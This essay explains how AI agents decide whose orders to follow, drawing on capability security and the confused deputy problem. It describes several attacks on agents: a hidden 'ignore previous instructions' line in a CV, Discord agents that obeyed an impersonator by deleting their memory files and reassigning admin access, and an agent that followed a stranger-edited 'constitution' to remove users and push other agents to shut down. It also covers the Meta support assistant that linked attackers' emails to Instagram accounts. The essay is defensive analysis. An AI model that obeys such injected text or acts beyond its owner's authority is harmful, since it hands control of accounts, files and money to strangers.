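# When an AI Agent Is Asked to Take Orders from Someone New

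## Who an agent takes orders from, and how that can change

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks over many steps. It may send email, edit files, run code or spend money on somebody's behalf. An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should act on. A personal assistant may have just one principal, while an agent inside a company may have a whole department, plus the firm that supplies the software.

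The list of principals changes over an agent's life. Someone lets a new contact message the agent, installs an add-on, changes the email address that recovers an account, or allows the agent to pass part of a job to a second agent. Any of these changes can let another party direct the agent, often without anyone having decided that it should. A careful designer can have the software check with an existing principal before the change takes effect, through a channel the newcomer cannot access. Or the designer can let the newcomer in and limit what it may direct. Checking takes people's attention and limits make the agent less useful, so neither suits every addition.

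### Principal, owner and authority

"Principal" is an old term in computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines it as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted", and therefore as the unit of accountability.

For agents, the more useful distinction is between principals and everyone else in the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. If Claude is translating, for example, the person who asked for the translation is a principal, and the person on the other side of the conversation is not. Claude should consider other people's interests, but they cannot give it orders. *Authorization Architectures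 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any entity whose authority or accountability matters when an agent uses a tool, including databases and web services. The narrower sense is better for asking who gives the orders, because an agent should not take orders from a database.

The distinction is harder to maintain than it used to be. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that deal with other people, such as one that haggles with a vendor and another that screens its owner's unsolicited mail. The haggling agent has to be useful enough to the vendor to get a deal done while still working only for the buyer.

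An owner is the principal who controls the agent's set-up and may add or remove other principals. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for the person who configures an agent and can change or revoke its permissions. It calls everyone else who interacts with the agent a non-owner. A principal doesn't have to be an owner. For example, five colleagues might all be able to ask an assistant to book rooms, while only one of them can authorize a sixth person to do so.

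A party's authority is what it is entitled to have the agent do, not what the agent is technically able to do. An assistant that can pay any invoice is able to pay one for a passer-by, but the passer-by has no authority to have it paid. Settings can be a poor guide to what an agent is able to do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the coding agent OpenCode in its normal mode and in a planning mode that restricts the built-in file editor. The agent could bring about the same 537 of 599 listed outcomes in both modes, because the planning mode left the command line open. Surapani and colleagues point out that authentication, such as a login, establishes who is asking but not whether that party may have a particular thing done.

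### Why a language model has trouble telling who is speaking

A conventional database can keep commands apart from data. A developer can pass it a customer's name so that the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models don't separate the two. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The owner's request, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page are all part of that sequence.

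Chat formats label some text as coming from the user and some as the output of a tool, and developers train models to give these labels different weight. But the labels are coarse. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the interfaces they tested had a single "user" role for everybody, so software serving several people has to add each speaker's name as ordinary text. Models also follow the labels less closely than their developers intend. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, even when the label doesn't match.

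Prompt injection exploits this by getting an agent to treat text in the material it reads as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's software scores job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If this works, the candidate directs the recruiter's software for that task without an account, a password or anyone's permission. Security specialists call such software a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

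So the software around the model has to establish identity from something other than the text, or else the model has to guess. Both happened with the same agent in an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the permanent account number behind the name had not changed, and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no history with them. There it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and reassigned administrative access, even though the account number still reliably identified the researcher. Shapira and colleagues suggest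 writing the owner's account number into the agent's standing instructions, but they consider this a partial fix that works only on Discord.

Models do better, though not perfectly, when the names attached to requests are genuine. Yang and colleagues ran 26 models through invented office scenarios. In one test, the models had to choose which requests to follow when people of different rank disagreed, and the best scored about 97 out of 100. In another, they had to guard confidential records while some of the simulated staff falsely claimed to have permission to see them. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping the records private fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but scored only 60.4 for helping the people who were entitled to an answer. A score of 97 may be tolerable for booking rooms, but it is a poor basis for deciding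 who controls a bank account. Yang and colleagues want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can audit, with checks outside the model.

### What a newcomer may receive

"Giving someone access" to an agent can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in size.

A newcomer has the least standing when the agent only reads their words as information and owes them nothing further. Anthropic asks Claude to treat emails, documents and search results this way, taking any instructions inside them into account as facts but not obeying them directly. Someone whom the agent merely reads is not a principal and has no authority over it, but they can try to gain some. In the Discord experiment, a researcher who did not own an agent told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Shapira and colleagues report that it returned 124 records, most of them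 unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. One rule that David C recommends would limit this kind of failure by reducing a model's privileges, while it processes text from some party, to those that party would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open the rest of the mailbox.

The next grant lets the newcomer direct the agent within limits. The agent now acts on the newcomer's requests, over certain matters or up to a certain sum, which makes the newcomer a principal. This grant includes the smaller one, since an agent must read a request to act on it. It can also begin without anyone deciding to make it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with only basic instructions often agreed when an outside vendor asked them to set up a monthly reminder in the user's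 name. (The researchers work for Wajo, which sells a rival assistant, so their comparisons deserve some caution.) A reminder does little harm, but the vendor had no standing to ask for one. This grant is manageable because the owner can work out in advance the worst that the limits allow, provided something firmer than the model's own judgment enforces them.

The largest grant is control, the power to change the limits or add other people. No list of permissions can capture it, because whoever has control can rewrite the list. A newcomer whose payment instructions the agent will obey up to £200 can, with control, raise that limit to £20,000. They can also add a third party the owner has never heard of, who may keep access after the owner removes the newcomer. So the owner cannot work out the worst case from the permissions she originally granted.

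An agent can give someone control over it through an act that looks like clerical work, such as saving a link. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a website where the non-owner could keep editing it. He later added rules, and the agent followed them by removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to a second agent without being asked.

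### An office assistant and four requests

Suppose the manager of a small firm sets up an AI office assistant to read and send her email, keep her calendar and pay suppliers from the firm's account. Because she set it up, she is its owner and, for now, its only principal. Four requests arrive in one week.

Suppose a stranger who met a user at a trade fair asks to message her assistant directly. He could already put text in front of the assistant by emailing her, but a direct message is probably more likely to be mistaken for one of hers, because she gives her own instructions that way. A chat also lets him try many times. And if the assistant books a meeting because he asked for one, he is already directing at least its use of her calendar, which she may not have meant to allow.

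Then she receives a request to install a calendar integration. An integration is outside software that supplies an agent with tools or data. It looks like equipment, so people do not usually suspect it of giving orders. Once she installs it, the company that runs it can see her appointments, and the assistant receives text through it, including the titles and notes of invitations from other people. Surapani and colleagues describe an email inbox as both a thing the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions, and the same is true of a shared calendar. The company and the people sending invitations would gain no authority, but they would all be able to put text in front of an assistant that can make payments.

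The third request comes from the assistant itself, which proposes to hire a subagent, a second agent that would handle the invoices. The assistant would become a principal of the subagent, so it should give the orders, and under Anthropic's rules whatever the subagent sends back counts as information rather than orders. Hiring the subagent would, however, change who can spend money. Chen and colleagues use a bank to show two ways to make such a change. If a case handler can already make payments alone and a second employee gets the same access, either of them can now pay anyone. If the second employee's job is instead to approve what the handler requests, each payment requires both of them.

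Software that creates subagents can easily end up with the first arrangement. The authors give a participant 1 point for each outcome it can bring about alone and half a point where it needs one other party, then average over all 599 outcomes. In the mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that asks the user for approval, the main assistant could produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user:

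(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

An assistant that it spawned also scored 0.764. If the invoice subagent copied its parent in this way, it would have access to the email and calendar as well as the payments, and every supplier who sent an invoice would be writing to it. A subagent that could only prepare payments for the owner to release would be a much smaller addition.

Last, a colleague asks for "the same access as the owner". This sounds like sharing a password, but it is the only one of the four requests that openly asks for control. If the manager agrees, her colleague can grant the other three requests herself, including any the manager has turned down, and can remove the manager. Even if the colleague is entirely honest, there are now two accounts whose theft would give a thief control of the assistant, and two people who may give it conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues found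 that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, reports that methods for tracking who acts for whom as people and agents join are still only proposals. If the colleague only wants to move appointments while the manager is on holiday, authority over the calendar for two weeks would be enough.

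It is also possible that the colleague never sent the message. Out-of-band confirmation addresses this by requiring an existing principal's approval over a channel that neither the requester nor the material the agent reads can write to. Here, the software might hold the change until the manager approves it in a separate app on her phone.

The channel used to confirm a request has to be independent of the one in doubt. NIST, the US standards institute, requires an independent second channel for out-of-band logins and forbids using email for it. The office assistant has a further reason to avoid email, because it can read and send the manager's mail, and an injected instruction could make it write her approval for her. Shapira and colleagues saw two agents choose the wrong channel. A researcher emailed them, posing as their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account.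 The agents messaged that same account to ask whether he was really their owner, and he said yes. They reached the right conclusion, but an impostor would have given the same answer. Even when the channel is sound, people often don't read what they approve.

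## Hardy's compiler: the confused deputy and the capability answer

If people often approve requests without reading them, a designer has good reason to rely on limits wherever they are enough. The best-known argument about what kind of limit works starts from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells it as "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

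### How a user overwrote the billing file

A compiler translates a written program into a form that a computer can run. Tymshare kept one in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.

The staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored.

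SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every check worked as intended. The user was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. No check covered whether the user was allowed to write to BILL. The operating system received the request from the compiler, and nothing in the request showed who had chosen the file.

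Hardy considers having the compiler inspect the file name, but finds a problem with every rule he tries. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse SYSX either, because some people had legitimate access to it. Refusing BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Narrowing the compiler's license to STAT wouldn't have been enough either, because a user could still have named STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics.

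The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but by Hardy's account it became wrong when the staff added the license. The compiler gained no new users, but when Tymshare gave it power over SYSX, everyone who could already tell it where to write gained some of that power. The manager of the small firm would do much the same if she connected a bank account to an assistant that already read strangers' email.

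Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", declaring whether it was acting on its own license or on the user's rights. A request to open BILL on the user's rights would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the system had permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already unwieldy, and when Hardy last wrote them down, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

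### What makes a deputy confused

In Hardy's diagnosis the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to express which one's authority it meant to use for a particular write. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns this into a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is a resource, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that party p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

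1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D carries out (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

All four conditions hold when o is "write" and r is BILL, but they also hold when r is STAT. The user had no right to write to STAT, the compiler had that right, and running the compiler caused the write, yet recording statistics there was part of the compiler's job.

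Gallo therefore refines the definition by asking whether the request picked the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. The user never picked STAT; the compiler wrote to it as part of its own housekeeping. A payment gateway's customer cannot move money between banks directly but is entitled to cause a payment, so the gateway is doing legitimate work on the customer's behalf. A deputy is confused only when the requester picks the target and has no right to cause the action, as when the user had the compiler write to BILL.

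Alan Karp gives a shorter definition in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread started by the computer scientist Mark Miller: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This is easier to remember, but read literally it would also cover the payment gateway. Karp writes that many of the people he works with on AI agent safety mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy, to be fixed by checking inputs more carefully or reducing the deputy's privileges. Checking would often require the deputy to know what each requester is allowed to do, and Karp points out that having this knowledge can violate a policy or a privacy law.

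### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

Most operating systems control access with access control lists. Each list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and records which accounts may do what with it. When a program tries to open the file, the system checks the list for the account the program is running under. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2026) describes ordinary Unix file permissions as a compressed access control list and notes that Linux and BSD now offer full ones as well.

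Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access control lists cannot support correct access decisions when an interaction has more than two principals, because necessary information is lost from one message to the next. At Tymshare, the compiler passed on the file name BILL without indicating that the user had chosen it.

The compiler's license was also an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a building whose doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone authorized. A person at such a door cannot indicate which of their rights they are using, or on whose behalf.

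Two Unix commands show the alternative. Both appear in Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), and both copy the contents of one file into another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two names, as text, and `cp` opens the files itself. The user might have typed any names, so `cp` needs the power to read and write every file that the user can.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the command shell open both files first. The shell then passes `cat` two references to the open files. `cat` could do this job with no other access at all, although on ordinary systems it still runs with everything the user has.

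The references that `cat` receives work much like capabilities. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, and a program cannot forge one.

Suppose Tymshare's system had used capabilities throughout. When the staff install the compiler, they give it a capability to STAT but no general right to SYSX. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to one of their own files. The compiler writes the statistics through the capability from the staff and the debugging output through the one from the user.

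The attack now fails when the user chooses the output file, because the user has no capability to BILL to give the compiler. Typing the name "BILL" does nothing, since the compiler does not open files by name. The operating system also doesn't have to determine on whose behalf the compiler is writing, because the capability the compiler uses shows this.

Hardy had feared that a system built this way would fill its storage with capabilities. But he reports that his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. However, he was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, one of those systems.

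### How one party comes to hold a reference to another

An object-capability system applies the same idea to everything in it. Programs, files and users' command shells are all objects, and an object can affect others only by sending messages along the references it holds. Miller and Shapiro follow the field's custom of giving objects human names. In their model, Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

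- Bob held the reference when the system started.
- Bob created Carol. The creator of an object receives the only reference to it.
- Bob's creator already had a reference to Carol and gave it to Bob when creating him.
- Alice, who has references to both Bob and Carol, sends Bob a message that includes her reference to Carol.

The paper sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path of references joins two groups of objects, none can form, because no object can introduce one group to the other. At Tymshare, by contrast, knowing a file's name was enough to reach it through the compiler.

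*Paradigm Regained* also separates permission from authority. Permission covers what an object may do directly. Authority covers everything it can bring about, including through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it in this sense without having permission. (The word here covers what Bob is able to achieve, not what he is entitled to.)

Under the rules, adding someone new can only mean giving them particular references, because the system has no central list of people whose orders count. Miller and Shapiro write that "object-capability systems have no principals" and that a human user is simply one more participant with a collection of references.

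The colleague who wanted "the same access as the owner" only needed to move appointments while the manager was on holiday. The manager could create a small program that forwards requests to move appointments and ignores everything else, and give the colleague a reference to it. Passing on a weaker version of what one has is called attenuation. The colleague can now move appointments but has gained no general standing to give orders. The program won't forward a request to pay an invoice or install an integration, however it is worded, so nobody needs to judge whether the colleague is senior or honest enough to make one. An agent that passes work to another agent can attenuate in the same way.

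The colleague could still pass the reference to anyone they can contact. The manager should therefore consider that several people might end up with it, and ask whether she would mind if any of them moved her appointments.

Giving the colleague a reference to the assistant itself would grant much more authority than giving them a reference to the calendar program. The colleague would have permission only to send the assistant messages, but the colleague's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, would include whatever those messages could persuade the assistant to do, such as paying suppliers.

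### Taking a reference back

A plain capability gives permanent access. If Alice wants to be able to end Bob's access to Carol, she has to put an intermediary between them before she gives Bob any access. Redell described this technique in 1974, and Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, shows it in a few lines of code.

Alice creates two objects that share an on/off setting. The "caretaker" forwards every message to Carol if the setting is on and returns an error if it is off. The "gate" changes the setting. Alice gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the gate. Bob can use the caretaker as though it were Carol until Alice turns the setting off.

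If Bob has meanwhile passed the caretaker to Ted, Ted loses access when Bob does, even if Alice doesn't know that Ted exists. But Alice cannot take back information that either of them has already read.

The simple caretaker also relies on Carol not to answer one of Bob's messages with a direct reference to herself, which would let him bypass the caretaker. Miller describes a stronger arrangement called a membrane. It wraps each reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a separate caretaker, and one switch turns off all the caretakers.

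Intermediaries make a system harder to audit. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access a given object. Miller and Shapiro point out that Bob would not be on the list for Carol, because strictly speaking he only has permission to use the caretaker. The list is misleading because Alice took the precaution of using a caretaker. To know what the people she has added can do, an owner would need to know how each intermediary behaves as well as who holds which reference.

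### Three myths about capabilities

Dennis and Van Horn had described capabilities in 1966, before Hardy wrote, but many researchers came to believe that capabilities either added nothing to access lists or had serious flaws. Miller and colleagues reply to three such beliefs.

The "Equivalence Myth" is the claim that access lists and capabilities are two ways of recording the same facts. Permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. An access list is a column of this table and a set of capabilities is a row, so the two seem interchangeable.

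Miller and colleagues answer that the table shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how they change and how programs refer to resources. A system with access lists needs a separate set of names for resources, so a program can name a file it has no right to use, as the Tymshare user did. Because somebody has to keep the lists up to date, these systems usually give permissions to whole user accounts, while capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own permissions.

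Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and capabilities are different. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights whenever it writes to a location. Under the capability rules, the system stops a program from obtaining a reference to a location it has no right to write to. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but the reverse is false. For example, a program under access control can store a reference to a protected location, because storing the reference does not write to that location, while the capability rules halt the program. Capability rules would have saved BILL because the user could not have passed the compiler a reference to it.

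The "Confinement Myth" is the claim that capabilities cannot stop access from spreading, since anyone who holds one can pass it on. Boebert made the best-known argument for it in 1984. Suppose Bob has clearance to see secrets and Alice does not. Bob may read files at Alice's level but must not write to them, or he could leak what he knows. Alice has a capability to write to a file at her level, and she stores it in that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability, and uses it to copy a secret into the file, where Alice can read it.

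This works only if a capability can travel wherever ordinary data can. Most capability systems handle the two separately, so Bob can receive data from Alice's level but not capabilities. The rule about introductions also helps, since Alice can't give Bob anything unless she already has a reference to him. According to Miller and Shapiro, Boebert later described the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

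But Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert is right about systems where a capability is a string of characters, unless their designers take extra precautions. This exception matters for AI agents because Gallo lists delegated user tokens among the things an agent holds, and many access tokens are strings that work for whoever presents them. If such a token appears in text a language model reads, the model can copy it into an email. The reply to Boebert therefore protects an assistant's owner only if the surrounding software keeps the tokens out of the model's reach.

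The caretaker is a counterexample to the "Irrevocability Myth", the claim that nobody can withdraw access once they have granted it. After Alice switches the caretaker off, Bob's reference to it no longer does anything. The myth has some truth in it, because Bob still holds the reference. A long chain of intermediaries could slow a system down, so KeyKOS and a related system, EROS, store where each chain leads.

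### When the deputy chooses by reading

Capabilities help a deputy keep its masters' authority apart, but the deputy still has to use each capability for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of someone at a locked door who tries every key on the ring until one works. This person holds distinct keys and can still become a confused deputy.

Rajani and colleagues defined a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location an attacker might want to change, the attacker either has no influence over what ends up there or could have written the same thing there directly. They found that capabilities block attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference, as the Tymshare user did with BILL, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

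In one of their examples, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place the attacker can't. The attacker never touches or names the protected location but decides its contents. In another, the trusted program writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a yes-or-no value the attacker controls. Every use of a capability in both programs is legitimate.

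Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities would be enough to prevent confused deputy attacks if trusted code never held a reference to anything that an attacker wanted and could not already write to. They admit this restriction would make their language useless for almost any practical purpose. Their alternative tracks provenance. It labels each value according to whose data influenced it and refuses to write values under an attacker's influence to protected locations. CaMeL, a design for language-model assistants, combines capabilities with this kind of tracking.

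But some outside influence is legitimate. A customer who submits a longer program to a pay-per-use compiler should get a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark the parts of a program that are supposed to respond to outsiders, and they exempt those parts from the test. The office assistant would need a large exemption, because a supplier's invoice is supposed to influence what the firm pays.

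The programmer of Hardy's compiler could decide in advance that one line of code would always use the capability to STAT and another would always use the capability from the user, and the user could not change those lines by naming a file. A language model chooses which capability to use as it works, based partly on what it has just read. Suppose the office assistant has separate capabilities for the calendar, the mailbox and the bank account, and a supplier's email contains a line telling it to pay an overdue balance. The supplier has no capability to the bank account, but if the model treats the line as the manager's wish, it will use its own to make the payment.

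Gallo proposes to prevent this by tying every action to the request that caused it. Each step could then use only the authority that came with the original request. If a user asked an agent only to summarize a document that contained an instruction to delete files, the deletion would be invalid even though the agent had the power to delete them. Gallo proves that no confused deputy can arise if the software follows this rule.

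The proof assumes that the software can reliably trace each action to its cause, but Gallo leaves open how to do this. He also acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence might treat an action the attacker prompted as its own housekeeping, which the rule doesn't restrict. The underlying difficulty, according to Siu, He and colleagues (2026) in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, is that whether an agent's action is authorized depends on whose instruction led to it, and with a language model this "must be inferred from neural network execution". They define an ideal function that would identify the responsible instruction, but note that a perfect implementation may not exist.

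A capability still limits the damage from a wrong choice. If the manager gives the assistant a reference that permits payments only to suppliers already on file, and no more than £200 a month in total, the assistant cannot send £20,000 to a stranger's account, even if a forged invoice deceives it. It could still be tricked into paying £200 to a supplier the firm owes nothing.

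## Meta's support assistant: adding an email address to someone else's account

A payment limit lets the office assistant's owner decide in advance how much she is willing to lose. Account recovery has no obvious equivalent, because its purpose is to give someone control of an account. In spring 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts, possibly as many as 20,000, by giving Meta's AI support assistant their own email addresses.

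### From launch to discovery

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, previewed its support assistant in December 2025 and rolled it out in March 2026. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically responding in under five seconds. It could already reset passwords on Facebook and would later act on requests inside Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, listed changing contact information among the assistant's uses.

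The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, about four weeks after the rollout, and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. The flaw may be older, since Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites messages on the chat service Telegram, reviewed by the news site 404 Media, as evidence that it had existed for several months.

Instructions for the attack spread widely on Telegram at the end of May. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. MacRumors (2026) also names the cosmetics retailer Sephora and Albert Renshaw, a developer who owned the name @albert, among those affected.

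Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Meta describes its count as a maximum, but *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, treats the total as a minimum. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says it counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized party had probably entered their account. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners.

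Even though the figure is a maximum, Meta seems to have been slow to notice the attacks. The figure averages roughly 450 accounts a day from 17 April to 31 May. In its March announcement, Meta had described another AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The Instagram attackers avoided the first of those signs by using a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the owner's home.

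### What the code proved

Krebs on Security describes the method shown in a video the attackers released. The attacker started a password reset on the target's account, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and with the code the attacker could choose a new password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the attacker gave only a username, an email address and a promise to send the code, without claiming to have lost a phone or forgotten a password.

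Sending a code to a new address catches typing mistakes and stops people from registering an address that belongs to someone else. In Meta's case, the returned code was good evidence that the attacker could read mail at the new address. But the account's owner had taken no part in the exchange, so the code was no evidence that the owner wanted that address to have any control over the account.

The system confirmed the addition with the newcomer rather than with the existing principal, the account owner. Meta could have sent the code to the email address or phone number already on file, or asked for approval on a device where the owner was logged in. An attacker who controlled none of these could not have added the address, and the owner would have learned of the attempt. When the requester supplies the address, a correct code shows only that they can read mail sent there, even though the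 two procedures look much alike on a screen.

The same mistake could affect the manager in the earlier example. If the stranger from the trade fair asks to message her assistant and the software texts him a code to "verify" him, the code will confirm that the phone is his, but the manager still won't have agreed to his request.

Some Instagram owners did have a working check of the second kind because they had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires further proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Accounts of the attack disagree about whether it helped. Tangermann writes that changing the email address allowed the attackers to complete two-factor authentication. But according to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also said the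 method failed against protected accounts. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the protection worked, because Meta had a reason to exaggerate it and the attackers had a reason to play it down. Tangermann may have mistaken the code sent to the new address for the second factor.

Two-factor authentication blocked the login, but not necessarily the password reset. Meta's count excludes everyone who had it enabled, so strangers may have changed other owners' passwords without getting into their accounts.

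### A bug in a separate code path, or a confused deputy?

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". A locked-out user could ask it to send a password reset link by email. Separate code should have compared the address the user gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug, the system sent the link even when the addresses differed.

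Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* treats the assistant as a modern version of Hardy's compiler. The assistant could start a reset, which the stranger could not do, and it used that power on an account the stranger picked. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly criticizes Meta for giving the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

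These explanations overlap more than they seem to. Stack Overflow accepts that a check elsewhere in the system never ran, and Meta accepts that nothing established the requester's right to the account. A system can be a confused deputy even if its language model worked as intended.

The attack was simple, which supports Meta's explanation. Experts who spoke to Reuters classed it as prompt injection, but the attackers hid no instructions in a document and apparently didn't have to pressure the model repeatedly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, thinks it hardly counts as one. An ordinary web form that lacked the same comparison would also have sent the link to the attacker.

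But in the videos, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account, and the assistant complies. Meta's letter mentions only a reset link that went to the wrong place. If Meta let the assistant change contact details for people who weren't logged in, the mistake was larger than one failed comparison, because every such change needed the owner's agreement. The product page lists contact changes without separating logged-in users from locked-out ones, so it doesn't show whether Meta allowed this. Only Meta could settle the question, and its letter includes neither code nor logs.

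Stack Overflow also argues that a human support worker would have stopped the attack, sensing something was wrong when a stranger tried to change a celebrity's recovery email. This is plausible for the White House account but less so for an unknown person's. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers also talk human support staff into handing over accounts. Still, a person handling hundreds of these requests might have become suspicious of the pattern.

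Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, goes further than the other critics. He thinks Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He also thinks chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. The Instagram takeovers are weak evidence for that view, because the attackers succeeded without having to overcome the model's judgment. Whether he is right depends on how much a repaired assistant would have to decide for itself.

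### What Meta changed

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty path. It required a security check on the affected accounts and told their users to choose new passwords through verified channels. A spokesperson said on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access the next day, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

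Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to make it check the address a requester gives against the account's existing information before any reset begins. It also promised to review similar recovery procedures across its other services. Both promises concern checks outside the conversation, where Stack Overflow also recommends placing them.

Meta reported the breach to Vermont as well as Maine and Nebraska. It planned to notify users on 19 June, according to Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). Class Action U's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* invites affected users to come forward, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or regulatory action over the incident, or of Meta restoring the tool.

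### Owners who have lost everything on file

Users had already sued Meta with the opposite complaint, that it gave too little help with account recovery. In *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users who had lost their accounts to hackers alleged that Meta did nothing to help them, because it had dismissed much of its support staff in late 2022 and early 2023. State attorneys general had written to Meta with similar complaints in March 2024. Their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2024), reports that complaints to New York's office about takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. One business owner told the attorneys general that Meta answered neither letters nor the forms in its help center.

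The assistant was partly a response to this. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler. It reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in relative terms in the US and Canada. That increase is an improvement only if the people recovering the accounts own them.

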